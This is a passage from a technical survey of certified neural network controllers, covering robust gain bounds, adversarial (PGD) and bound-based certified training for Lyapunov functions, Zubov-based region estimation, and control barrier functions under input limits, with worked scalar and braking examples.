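The choice of s determines what this proves. With s = 0, V can never rise, which is the condition for stability. With s = γ²d² − e², the inequality limits how much the loop amplifies the disturbance d in the output e. Since V is never negative, the sum of e² over a run is at most γ² times the sum of d², plus V at the start. V is zero at the target, so for a run that starts there, the square root of the sum of e² is at most γ times the square root of the sum of d². The loop's ℓ2 gain is the largest ratio of these two roots over all such runs, so γ is an upper bound on it.

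The scalar loop is x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + w(t) while |x| is at most 1. With e = x, V = 1.25x² and γ = 1.25, the supply exceeds the rise in V by 0.2(x − 1.25w)². This is never negative, so the loop has a gain of at most 1.25. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant disturbance w makes the state converge to 1.25w.

The standard definition, as van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, gives it, covers every starting state. A controller with limited force often cannot meet it, so Junnarkar and colleagues restrict the definition to a bounded region and bounded disturbances. They require two conditions for every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance, where x⁺ is the next state:

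1. Invariance: V(x⁺) ≤ ρ.
2. Performance: V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e).

The first condition ensures that a run starting in the region never leaves it, so the second condition applies at every step. Summing the second condition over the steps gives the budget inequality. The first condition is necessary because a positive supply lets V rise, and many small rises could carry the state out of the region. If s = 0, the second condition implies the first.

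In the scalar loop with its force limit, the set |x| ≤ 2 is invariant for disturbances up to 0.6, but V = 1.25x² fails the dissipation condition on it. At x = 2 with no disturbance, V falls only from 5 to 2.45, while the supply rate requires a fall of 4. V = 5x² satisfies both the invariance and dissipation conditions on this set with γ = 3.6. A designer who accepts a weaker gain bound can therefore certify a larger region.

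### An unknown gain as a variable for the attacker

A motor that delivers 20 per cent less torque than its model predicts changes the plant's gain, the factor by which it responds to a command. The gain margin is the range of such factors for which the loop stays stable. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, describe it as one of the safety factors that engineers use because no model matches the real system. In the scalar loop, a factor g on the control input makes the next state (1.2 − g)x near zero, so the loop is stable under small deviations for g between 0.2 and 2.2. The factor also changes the force limit to g, so the loop converges only from |x| < 5g. At g = 0.75 the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 5 to |x| < 3.75, although the gain is well inside the margin.

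Junnarkar and colleagues allow for more than one fixed wrong factor. The torque on their pendulum is u + Δ(u), where u is the motor's command after the torque limit and Δ is an unknown operator that may be nonlinear and change over time. The designer knows only that its output w never exceeds a quarter of its input u in size:

0.25²u² − w² ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint, an inequality that describes an unknown or complicated component through the squares and products of its inputs and outputs.

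A verifier cannot check every possible operator, but at a single step, any operator that meets the constraint contributes only a number between −0.25u and 0.25u. Junnarkar and colleagues write this number as w = 0.25w̃u, with w̃ between −1 and 1, which covers every permitted w and no others. The unknown operator becomes one more bounded variable, which PGD can adjust and α,β-CROWN can bound together with the state. If w has several components, one set of variables determines its direction and another determines its length. The construction works directly when the operator's input depends only on the state and the disturbance. For more general constraints, the designer may have to assume an explicit limit on w.

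The attacker can choose a new w̃ at every step, so the certificate also covers a gain that jumps between 0.75 and 1.25 every hundredth of a second. For a designer who needs robustness only to a fixed, unknown gain, the certified region may be smaller than necessary. This does not happen in the scalar loop, because the weakest gain is the worst one at every step far from zero.

### Random samples, counterexamples and anchor states

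The pendulum is half a metre long and weighs 0.15 kilograms. Its controller reads the angle and speed, and has eight ReLUs and two memory variables. The closed loop therefore has four state variables, and the attack and the proof add a fifth dimension, either the disturbance d or the variable w̃. The storage function V is a quadratic multiplied by a factor from a second neural network. In the first experiment this factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so V is positive away from the target regardless of what the network learns. Training starts with a controller and a quadratic V from an older, convex method.

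Training then reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

- The first is the average violation at random points. Each point combines a state, a disturbance and, where there is one, a value of w̃, all drawn uniformly from their boxes.
- The second is the average violation at counterexamples. PGD searches over the same variables jointly, and a ranked store keeps the worst points it finds.
- The third makes the region grow through the same kind of penalty that Yang and colleagues use, here at 1,024 anchor states around the region that the initial V covers. The inner anchors, from 75 per cent of the initial level upwards, keep the region from shrinking. The outer ones, at up to 130 per cent, pull it outwards.

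The first two losses have ten times the weight of the third. When PGD finds no violation for several rounds in a row, the training box grows to include states from which simulated runs converge.

After training, they bisect on the level ρ, as Yang and colleagues do. They test each candidate with PGD first, then use α,β-CROWN to check invariance and, if that holds, performance.

### Certified areas and computation times

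Junnarkar and colleagues compare four certificates in each experiment. The areas are in radians times radians per second, and the times are for one desktop computer with a fast graphics card.

| Certificate | Area, disturbance torque | Time | Area, uncertain gain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN before training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
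| Trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

In the first experiment, the last area is 78 times the first, mostly because the verification method changed. The first two rows use the same controller and the same V, and changing the verification method alone enlarges the area by a factor of 51. Training adds a factor of 1.5 in the first experiment and 1.35 in the second. Training also took only 6 of the 32 minutes in the last row and 19 of the 115 minutes, and verification took the rest.

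The older method is fast because it reduces the proof to linear matrix inequalities, which a convex program can solve in seconds. These are conditions that certain matrices, linear in the unknowns, have no negative eigenvalues. But the method has to replace every nonlinear part with a quadratic constraint, including parts that the designer knows exactly, such as the sine of the angle and the torque limit. In the scalar loop on |x| ≤ 4, such a constraint only requires the clipped command to lie between −x/4 and −x. The much weaker controller u = −x/4 also satisfies it, and gives the loop x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + w(t), which amplifies a constant disturbance twentyfold. No proof from this constraint can therefore establish a gain below 20, although the real loop amplifies small disturbances by only 1.25. α,β-CROWN works with the sine and the torque limit directly, and Junnarkar and colleagues keep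 the quadratic constraint for the one component that is unknown.

The factor of 51 may still overstate the new method's advantage. The matrix inequalities had to use a V from a design without a torque limit, and the search varied only the level and the constraints. A program free to choose V for this region might have certified more. The constraints could also be improved. *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers*, a Berkeley thesis that presents both approaches, proposes replacing quadratic constraints with polynomial ones to describe known nonlinearities more closely.

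The areas in the second experiment are smaller except in the first row, which may be because the motor has little torque to spare. Its maximum torque is 1.02 times the largest torque that gravity can exert, so without disturbances it can hold the pendulum still at any angle. Against the worst disturbance torque, it can do so only up to 67 degrees from upright. If instead a quarter of the commanded torque is missing, it can do so only up to 50 degrees.

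The areas cover only the pendulum's angle and speed, while the proof covers four variables. A pair of angle and speed counts towards the area if some setting of the controller's memory puts the full state in the certified region. The guarantee for that pair therefore depends on starting the memory at a suitable value. The memory can be set this way because the controller reads both angle and speed, but a controller whose memory always starts at zero may have a smaller region. The proof also requires a box that contains the region. Junnarkar and colleagues determine this box by sampling and add a small margin, so it could miss a thin part of the region that no sample reached.

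The gain bound, γ = 100, is weak. Close to upright, gravity pulls the pendulum over with 0.74 newton metres per radian, and the controller has to push back harder than that. A constant outside torque then tips the pendulum by an angle equal to that torque divided by the difference between the controller's push and gravity's pull, both per radian. A gain of 100 allows this difference to be as small as 0.01 newton metres per radian, or 1.4 per cent of gravity's pull, so probably almost any controller that balances the pendulum meets the bound for small deviations. The bound is even weaker for large disturbances. If the outside torque stays at its limit of 0.075 newton metres, the bound allows a root-mean-square output of 7.5, which as an angle would be more than a full turn. The useful guarantee in this experiment is invariance, which keeps the pendulum in the certified region under any sequence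 of allowed torques.

Like the earlier Lyapunov proofs, this one leaves out a small ball around the origin, with a radius of about 0.03, or an angle of 1.8 degrees. Without an outside torque, the pendulum might oscillate inside this ball forever. Strictly, that would violate any finite gain bound, because the output would add up without limit while the disturbance was zero. In practice, such a small oscillation would rarely matter.

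All these results come from a single plant, simulated in 0.01-second steps. Other work on a pendulum measures how large a disturbance a certificate can withstand, rather than how large a region it can cover. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (2026) trains certificates to tolerate changes in the plant's dynamics, using adversarial training and limits on how steeply the certificate may vary. On a pendulum and a two-dimensional spacecraft-style docking task, this increased the certified size of the change by a factor of up to 4.6 over a baseline, and success rates under strong changes by a factor of up to 2.4.

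### The area without PGD violations

For the disturbance experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues report the largest area in which PGD found no violation of the two conditions. Before training, this area and the certified one are both 8.2. After training the controller and V, the PGD area is 13.1 and the certified area is 12.5. For the trained controller and this V, the largest region on which the conditions hold has an area between these two values. The certified area is 95 per cent of the PGD area. This gap is narrow, but it is about twice as wide in the full four-dimensional state space, because the volume of a region here grows roughly with the square of its area.

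Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to looser bounds. The initial V is quadratic, but the trained V contains a network with two layers of 128 units, which the verifier has to bound at both the current and next states. They call the gap inevitable, but splitting the region further would reduce it, so it also depends on how much time the verifier had.

Training probably contributed to the gap in another way. The losses penalise violations but do not reward satisfying the conditions with a margin, and the anchor states push the region outwards until the conditions start to fail. The resulting region is likely to have many states where the conditions only just hold, and there even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof. PGD may also have missed violations between 12.5 and 13.1, which would explain part of the gap.

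Neither area measures the full region in which the controller is safe. The violations that PGD finds here are counterexamples to a certificate, not failing trajectories. Before training, PGD found violations just beyond the certified area of 8.2, leaving no gap between attack and proof. Junnarkar and colleagues then retrained only V, kept the same controller, and certified an area of 10.8. The earlier gap of zero therefore showed only that the first V could not certify a larger area, since the same controller withstands every allowed torque from many states outside the first region.

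To find where the controller fails, an attacker would have to start the pendulum outside the certified region and search for a sequence of torques that tips it over. Junnarkar and colleagues report no such search, so the distance between 12.5 and the controller's true robust region is unknown.

### Changes in gain and phase together

An uncertainty of 25 per cent is small by the standards of control engineering. Seiler and colleagues give a gain margin of 6 decibels in either direction as a typical requirement, which means that the loop must tolerate half or double the expected gain. The range from 0.75 to 1.25 corresponds to −2.5 and +1.9 decibels. To cover the 6-decibel margin, the constraint would need unequal limits, from half the gain to double, because raising the 25 per cent to 100 would include a gain of zero, at which the pendulum falls whatever the controller does. At half the gain,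 the motor could hold the pendulum still only up to 31 degrees.

Real systems also respond with a delay, which shifts a sine wave by some fraction of its cycle. The phase margin is the largest such shift that the loop tolerates. The constraint in the pendulum experiment excludes delays because it applies at every step. It forces w to be zero whenever the command passes through zero, when a delayed torque would still be acting. The certificate therefore covers changes in gain but not in phase.

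Separate margins for gain and phase can mislead as well. Seiler and colleagues present a loop that tolerates any gain between 0.2 and 2.1 times the expected one, or a phase shift of up to 45 degrees, and yet becomes unstable under a small combination of both. They warn that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can produce such loops, and neural networks are a very rich class. The remedy is the disk margin, which multiplies the plant's response by a complex number whose size represents the change in gain and whose angle represents the change in phase. In its symmetric form, the number is

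f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2),

where δ is any complex number smaller than α in size. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train controllers with a guaranteed disk margin of 0.353. This margin covers gains from 0.70 to 1.43 times the expected gain and phase shifts of up to 20 degrees, including combinations within the disk. Their method uses no attacks. After each step of reinforcement learning, it checks whether a matrix inequality certifies the new controller. If not, a convex program replaces the controller with a nearby certified one.

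The method was tested on a simulated cart that carries a flexible rod, with a reward for staying near the target and using little force. The maximum reward was 4,000. Two neural controllers without any guarantee reached about 3,000, the neural controller with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500. The guaranteed network therefore earned a quarter less than the other networks, but much more than the linear controller. Each figure is an average over only three training runs. The certificate applies to a simpler model than the simulated one, with a rigid rod and no limit on the force.

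In a related experiment in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) rewarded pendulum controllers only for using little torque. Unconstrained networks learned to apply none, and the pendulum fell. A network that had to satisfy the matrix inequality for stability kept the pendulum up, with about a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee.

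The disk-margin method can handle delays because it constrains totals over time. Up to any time, the sum of the squares of the operator's output may not exceed a fixed multiple of the same sum for its input. A delayed signal can satisfy this even if it breaks the limit at single moments. α,β-CROWN is used to check one step at a time, so that check cannot use such a constraint directly. Junnarkar and colleagues name the extension to constraints on totals as future work. Until then, a designer has to choose between a proof that includes phase but describes the sine and the torque limit loosely or not at all, and a proof that treats the sine and the torque limit exactly but covers only gain.

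## Training on guaranteed bounds instead of attacks

Attack-guided training stops when PGD finds no more violations, but the verifier's bounds may still be so loose that the proof takes hours or fails. Certified training puts those bounds into the training loss, so gradient descent favours networks on which they are tight.

### One function, two networks

A function with two ReLUs shows why PGD cannot do the same. Let

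F(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x),

and suppose a certificate requires F to be positive for every x between −1 and 1. For negative x both ReLUs are zero and F is 0.25. For positive x, F is 0.25 + x. The minimum is therefore 0.25, and PGD finds no violation.

A verifier has to bound F from below. Both ReLUs can be on or off, so it replaces ReLU(2x) with the lower line 2αx and ReLU(x) with the upper line (x + 1)/2:

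F(x) ≥ (2α − 0.5)x − 0.25.

With α = 0, the lowest value of this line is −0.75, at x = 1. The best slope, α = 0.25, raises it only to −0.25, so no slope proves that F is positive. The bound is loose because it treats the two ReLUs separately, although the first always adds twice what the second subtracts.

Cutting the interval at zero solves the problem. Both ReLUs are off on the left half and active on the right, and the bound is exactly 0.25 on each half. But the number of pieces doubles with each variable the verifier has to cut. If F had eight variables, with a term ReLU(2xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ) for each, the verifier would have to cut all eight, which gives 256 pieces.

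The network 0.25 + ReLU(x) computes the same function, and the verifier proves it positive without any cut. Both networks belong to a family,

0.25 + ReLU((1 + c)x) − c·ReLU(x),

with c = 1 for the first and c = 0 for the second. The output is the same for every c, so an attack gives training no reason to change c. The best lower bound is 0.25 − c/2, so training on the bound pushes c down, and once c is below 0.5 the proof needs no cut. The weight penalty that Yang and colleagues use would also lower c, but it acts on all weights, including those that do not loosen the bound.

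### Splitting the box during training

Certified training comes from image classification. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a verifier gives an upper bound. Certified training minimises the upper bound, but it takes longer and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

A classifier's guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood of each image, while a Lyapunov condition has to hold throughout a box of states. A single bound over such a box is far too loose to guide training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore split the box while they train. They keep Yang and colleagues' condition and measure of violation, essentially the smaller of V's excess over its permitted value and its distance below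 the level ρ. Training repeats these steps:

1. On each piece of the box, compute a guaranteed upper bound on the violation. Also run PGD on the piece to find an actual violation.
2. Adjust the controller and V by gradient descent to reduce both numbers.
3. After each pass through the pieces, halve every piece whose bound is still positive. Cut along the variable that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.

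The scalar loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with a control force of at most 1, shows where the cuts fall. Take V = |x|, κ = 0.05, ρ = 3.9 and a box of |x| ≤ 6. Between 3 and 5.5 the controller applies its full force, so V exceeds its permitted value by 0.25x − 1. A piece is proved if either of the two upper bounds is zero or less:

| Piece | Bound on the excess of V | Bound on ρ − V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
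| 3 to 5.5 | 0.375 | 0.9 | cut |
| 3 to 4.25 | 0.063 | 0.9 | cut |
| 4.25 to 5.5 | 0.375 | −0.35 | proved |
| 3 to 3.625 | −0.094 | 0.9 | proved |
| 3.625 to 4.25 | 0.063 | 0.275 | cut |
| 3.625 to 3.938 | −0.016 | 0.275 | proved |
| 3.938 to 4.25 | 0.063 | −0.038 | proved |

The condition holds throughout this interval, but the proof needs small pieces near 3.9, where the reason it holds changes from one alternative to the other. A uniform grid fine enough for that spot would put most of its pieces where larger ones would work.

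Bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the bounds are differentiable in the network's weights and gradient descent can use them. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues describe this as a practical advantage over solvers such as dReal, which return a state or a proof but no gradient.

Another term keeps the certified region from shrinking to nothing. When too few random states in the box have V below ρ, it penalises the states where V is too high. Unlike Yang and colleagues' penalty, this term does not need a linear-quadratic regulator.

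The PGD term probably matters less. Its weight is one ten-thousandth of the bound term's. It is also active only on pieces where the bound term is active, because the bound is always at least as large as any violation PGD finds. Shi and colleagues include the PGD term to remove most counterexamples early, but they don't report a run without it.

### Results on the quadrotors

Shi and colleagues compared their method with Yang and colleagues' method on the planar quadrotor, once with full state readings and once with the lidar and observer. The network architectures are the same, and volumes are in the units of the state.

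| | Full state, attacks | Full state, bounds | Lidar, attacks | Lidar, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified volume | 3.29 | 54.39 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 7.5 min | 2.0 h |
| Verification | 1.1 h | 49 s | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |
| Total | 1.24 h | 1.51 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

For the lidar quadrotor, the certified volume grew by a factor of 164. In eight dimensions, that makes the region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and it still fills only about a thousandth of the box. Verification took an eleventh of the time, although a larger region normally takes longer to verify.

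Part of the verification work moved into training, however. The lidar box was in 44,032 pieces when training started and 20 million when it ended, and 94 per cent of those needed no further splitting. Shi and colleagues load these pieces into α,β-CROWN, which then has to split only the remaining 6 per cent. It still visited 2.7 billion pieces, more than 2,000 for each one left unproved. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole box, it had not finished after 12 hours. The total time for training and verification is therefore the fairer comparison. Training on bounds cut that total by more than two thirds for the lidar quadrotor but increased it slightly for the quadrotor with full state readings.

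The toy function suggests why the saved pieces matter so much. Once the interval is cut at zero, the bound on each half no longer depends on c, so training on the two halves does not favour a simpler network. Splitting makes the training signal more accurate but does less to produce networks that are easy to verify without those cuts.

Verification for the full-state quadrotor took 144 seconds without the saved pieces, 27 times faster than for the attack-trained network, so the networks themselves had become easier to verify. The May 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues reports only a fivefold speed-up for a planar quadrotor, probably from an earlier version of the experiment. A controller trained with this method is also a test case in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), where a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations.

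### Zubov's equation

Shi and colleagues fix the box in advance, so the certified region cannot extend beyond it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, let the box grow during training. They first train the controller and V towards a function that marks the whole region of attraction, then use attacks to find counterexamples, as earlier methods did.

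That function, W, comes from a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov. It is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 in the rest of the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. In the version that Li and colleagues use for continuous time, its rate of change along the motion is

−a(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖ᵖ,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target and a and p are positive constants. If a function satisfies these conditions, the states with W below 1 are exactly the region of attraction.

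The plant dx/dt = −x + x³ has a solution in closed form. The state returns to zero from anywhere between −1 and 1, stays put at ±1 and grows beyond. With a = 1 and p = 2, the solution is

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²).

W reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1, and the level set W ≤ 0.99 extends to |x| = 0.997. The simpler function x² also falls throughout the region, but its values don't show where the region ends. W always reaches 1 at the region's boundary, so the target level is known before training.

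The value of W at a given state comes from adding up ‖x‖ᵖ over the whole run from that state, multiplying the total by a and applying the hyperbolic tangent, which maps the numbers from zero to infinity onto the range from 0 to 1. A run that never returns has an infinite total and gets W = 1. Simulation could therefore give the correct value of W at any state, but simulating every run until it converges would be slow. Li and colleagues simulate only about 0.05 seconds and use the network's own value of W at the end of that stretch to account for the rest of the run.

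### Sampling and growth of the box

Training needs states from both sides of the region's edge. The level set can collapse towards the target if all the states are outside, and no training signal makes it expand if they are all inside. Random sampling fails in higher dimensions because almost every sample falls outside. Even after training, the region for the cart-pole filled less than 1 per cent of the box. Li and colleagues therefore use PGD to move one batch of samples to where the network's V is below a level close to 1, and another to where V is as near 1 as possible.

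Training starts with a small box. At regular intervals, Li and colleagues simulate runs from states inside the current level set and keep the runs that converge. They extend the box to the farthest points these runs reach, then enlarge it slightly in all directions.

A mass on a frictionless track shows why the whole run matters, not just its starting point. Suppose the maximum acceleration is 1 and the box covers positions and speeds from −1 to 1. A mass at position 1 with an outward speed of 1 reaches position 1.5 under full braking before it turns back. No controller can keep this run in the box, so a certificate on the fixed box has to exclude the starting state. If the box grows to include the overshoot, the certified region can include that state. For this system, the box grew from ±1 in both position and speed to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in speed.

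### The counterexample stage

The first stage produces a controller that works in simulation but still has violations. The second is counterexample-guided training with PGD, much like that of Yang and colleagues, with a penalty that stops the level sets from changing much. Li and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor:

- With random samples in place of PGD-chosen ones, no controller passed any test, not even convergence in simulated runs.
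- With the second stage alone, none passed either. Without a good start, counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them.
- With the first stage alone, simulated runs from the level set converged in every trial, but PGD found violations each time.
- With both stages, PGD found none, and every cart-pole controller passed formal verification.

The proof covers a band of states in which V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. V must fall throughout the band, and the motion must point inwards wherever the level set touches the side of the box. If both conditions hold, every run that starts below c₂ drops below c₁ in finite time and never rises above it again. The excluded core, where V is below c₁, is itself an invariant set, unlike the small box or ball around the target that earlier proofs left out. It takes up less than 0.1 per cent of the region in the systems with a formal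 proof.

Li and colleagues also avoid bisecting on the level. When α,β-CROWN cannot prove a piece, it searches that piece for a counterexample. If it finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude that state. Narrowing the band only removes states from the claim, so every piece already proved stays proved and a single run is enough.

The volumes below are averages over five training runs. Li and colleagues reran the earlier methods, and the table gives the best result among them.

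| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Evidence for the two-stage volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, torque limit 8.15mgl | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof in 4 s |
| Pendulum, torque limit 1.02mgl | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | proof in 4 s |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 24 | 122 | proof in 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof in 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | no violation found by PGD |
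| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulated runs only |

The advertised 150,000-fold increase is for the planar quadrotor, and it measures a volume that an attack failed to refute, not a certified one. For this system, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that the loop never leaves the smaller set V ≤ 0.2, which does not show that the quadrotor converges. On the 12-variable quadrotor, longer PGD runs often still found violations after the second stage. However, more than a million simulated runs converged, so the violations may be flaws in V rather than in the controller.

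Where there is a proof, much of the increase in region size comes from the larger box. The new regions are larger than the entire boxes that Shi and colleagues use, so no method confined to those boxes could have matched them. This supports letting the box grow, but it is little evidence about whether the earlier methods would do worse in a larger box.

For the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was roughly 30 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, which returned no result for the cart-pole. Continuous time makes the proof harder because the condition multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's velocity, and straight lines fit a product of two uncertain quantities poorly. This is probably part of why the cart-pole took 21 hours. Shi and colleagues verified a discrete-time cart-pole in 68 seconds, or 2.7 seconds with the saved pieces, but the verified volume was only 1.35.

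The reruns also provide a rare independent check on certified training. On the pendulum with the lower torque limit, Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in 40 per cent of trials and Yang and colleagues' in 60 per cent. With the higher limit, they succeeded in 80 and 100 per cent. There were only five trials per system, and the testers were promoting a competing method, although two of them had also worked on Shi and colleagues' method. Still, the results give no evidence that training on bounds succeeds more often.

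### Combining the two signals

An attack returns a state where the condition fails, so its gradient points towards a better controller or a better V. A bound covers every state in a piece, but it can be positive because of a real violation or because the bound is loose, and its gradient doesn't separate the two. The attack therefore gives a more direct training signal early on, when real violations are common. Once they are rare, the attack finds little to correct, and training can progress only by lowering the bound.

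Computing the bound for a single piece takes little compute. According to the tutorial, one pass of bound propagation takes about as long as computing a gradient, and Shi and colleagues' PGD takes ten gradient steps on each piece. Tight bounds inside the network would require many such passes, so Shi and colleagues use interval arithmetic for the hidden layers. Certified training is slow because of the number of pieces, which reached 29 million for the full-state quadrotor.

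For image classifiers, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proposes a weighted average of the attack's result and the verifier's bound. In the toy family, with weight β on the bound, this average is 0.25 − βc/2. At β = 1 it is positive only if c is below 0.5, and such a network can be verified without a cut. At β = 0.4 it is positive for c below 1.25, so training accepts the original F and leaves the cut to the verifier. A smaller β restricts the network less but makes the later proof longer. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that mixed losses like this have been more successful than pure bounds, with better ordinary accuracy and stronger results when the verifier can split the problem.

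For control, the tutorial recommends a similar mixture of minimising the bound on each piece, splitting the pieces where the bound stays positive, and keeping the counterexample loss as a safeguard. The small pieces also help the attack, because PGD has less space to search. According to the tutorial, purely attack-guided training tends to need a specially designed starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify. The first stage of the two-stage method supplies such a starting point, and certified training could in principle replace the counterexample stage that follows.

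*Hyperlyve* (2026) combines the two in the opposite order. An exact verifier for ReLU networks first finds counterexamples, including ones that PGD might miss. A local search then makes each one more informative by moving it to the worst violation nearby before it enters the training set.

Another option is to improve the bounds without changing the training loss. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* limits how sharply a smooth network can curve and uses Taylor expansions to bound its output. Each piece takes slightly longer to bound, but the method needs far fewer pieces.

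The number of pieces still grows with the number of state variables, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their systems are all low-dimensional. Certificates with a simpler form can scale to larger systems. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train controllers on guaranteed bounds so that a region with flat sides is invariant, meaning that a state that starts in the region stays there. This is a weaker guarantee than convergence to a target, but the condition only requires certain bounds to have the right sign, and the method handled more than 50 state variables. In *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) certify contraction, which means that any two runs approach each other. They check a whole box at once through 2ⁿ corner cases,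 where n is the number of state variables. A planar quadrotor requires 64 cases and one in three dimensions requires 4,096, which a graphics processor can check in parallel.

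## Barrier functions when control force is limited

Most of the certificates so far apply to one trained controller, whereas a control barrier function applies to the plant. It defines a set of states and guarantees that in each of them some permitted control input keeps the state in the set. Any controller can operate in this set, provided that a small program corrects its output where necessary. According to *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024), the method spread after Ames and colleagues proposed in 2014 to compute the correction by quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The guarantee fails wherever the correction needs more force than the motors or brakes can supply, and attacks on barrier functions search for such states.

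### The barrier inequality and the safety filter

Let h be the barrier function. The claimed safe set consists of the states with h ≥ 0, and it must contain no state that the designer considers unsafe. The barrier inequality requires that in every state some permitted input gives

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. By Nagumo's theorem, a set is invariant if the motion never points outwards at its boundary, so a proof of invariance only has to check the boundary.

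The correcting program is a safety filter. It applies the permitted input that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the one the controller proposes. If the proposed input already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

As an example, take a vehicle at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v, with brakes that can decelerate it by at most 2 (all in metres and seconds). The candidate is h = d − v. Since d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate u, the deceleration,

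dh/dt = u − v.

With α(h) = h, the filter requires u ≥ 2v − d. At a speed of 1, it lets the vehicle coast at a distance of 3 but requires a deceleration of at least 0.5 at a distance of 1.5.

On the boundary, d equals v and the filter requires u ≥ v. Above a speed of 2, the brakes cannot deliver this, a condition called saturation. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) lets the filter relax the inequality in such states. The filter then always returns an input, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

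The candidate d − v comes from a standard method. The safety requirement is d ≥ 0, but d cannot serve as the barrier function because the brakes affect distance only indirectly, by changing the speed. The method therefore adds a multiple of d's rate of change, which is −v, regardless of how strong the brakes are.

### Which counterexamples expose danger

Full braking stops the vehicle within v²/4 metres. Comparing this distance with d shows what each boundary state means for safety:

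| Speed and distance | Deceleration that h requires | Stopping distance | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | stops |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | stops 0.75 m before the wall |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25 | hits the wall at 2.2 m/s |

The state at speed 3 is only a counterexample to the certificate, but the state at speed 5 is a real danger, because it is in the claimed safe set and no controller can prevent a crash from there. The dividing line is at speed 4. An engineer cannot find it from the size of the violation, v − 2, which grows steadily from speed 2 upwards. Telling the two kinds of counterexample apart requires knowing the best possible manoeuvre from each state, which is easy to work out for a braking vehicle but hard for most other plants.

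For the same h, whether a vehicle reaches the dangerous state depends on the filter. Suppose it coasts at speed 5 from a distance of 10. A filter that intervenes only at the boundary, like the one Liu and colleagues use, would let it coast to a distance of 5 and then brake too late, although full braking at the start would have stopped it with 3.75 metres to spare. A filter with α(h) = h begins to brake at once, never needs a deceleration above 1.84, and prevents the crash. But this filter doesn't guarantee safety either, because from speed 6 and distance 12 it would need a deceleration of 2.2, which is more than the vehicle can produce.

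The candidate is also too strict at low speeds. At speed 2 the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop, but h requires 2. The function d − v²/4 corrects both errors. Under full braking its rate of change is zero at every speed, so the attack finds no violation. Its safe set contains every state from which the vehicle can stop in time.

Some counterexamples show a fault in the controller rather than in the barrier function. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) describes one for an unmanned aircraft avoiding a tree trunk. The solver dReal rejected the barrier function h because, in one state close to the boundary, the aircraft's usual controller made h fall at a rate of 1.30. With no steering, h would have risen slightly. A safety filter would have replaced the controller's command there, so the barrier function was sound at that state.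 Zhang and colleagues therefore check whether at least one permitted input satisfies the inequality, whatever the usual controller does.

### A quadcopter balancing a pendulum

Liu and colleagues start from the standard recipe and subtract a learned term:

h*(x) = h(x) − (N(x) − N(x₀))².

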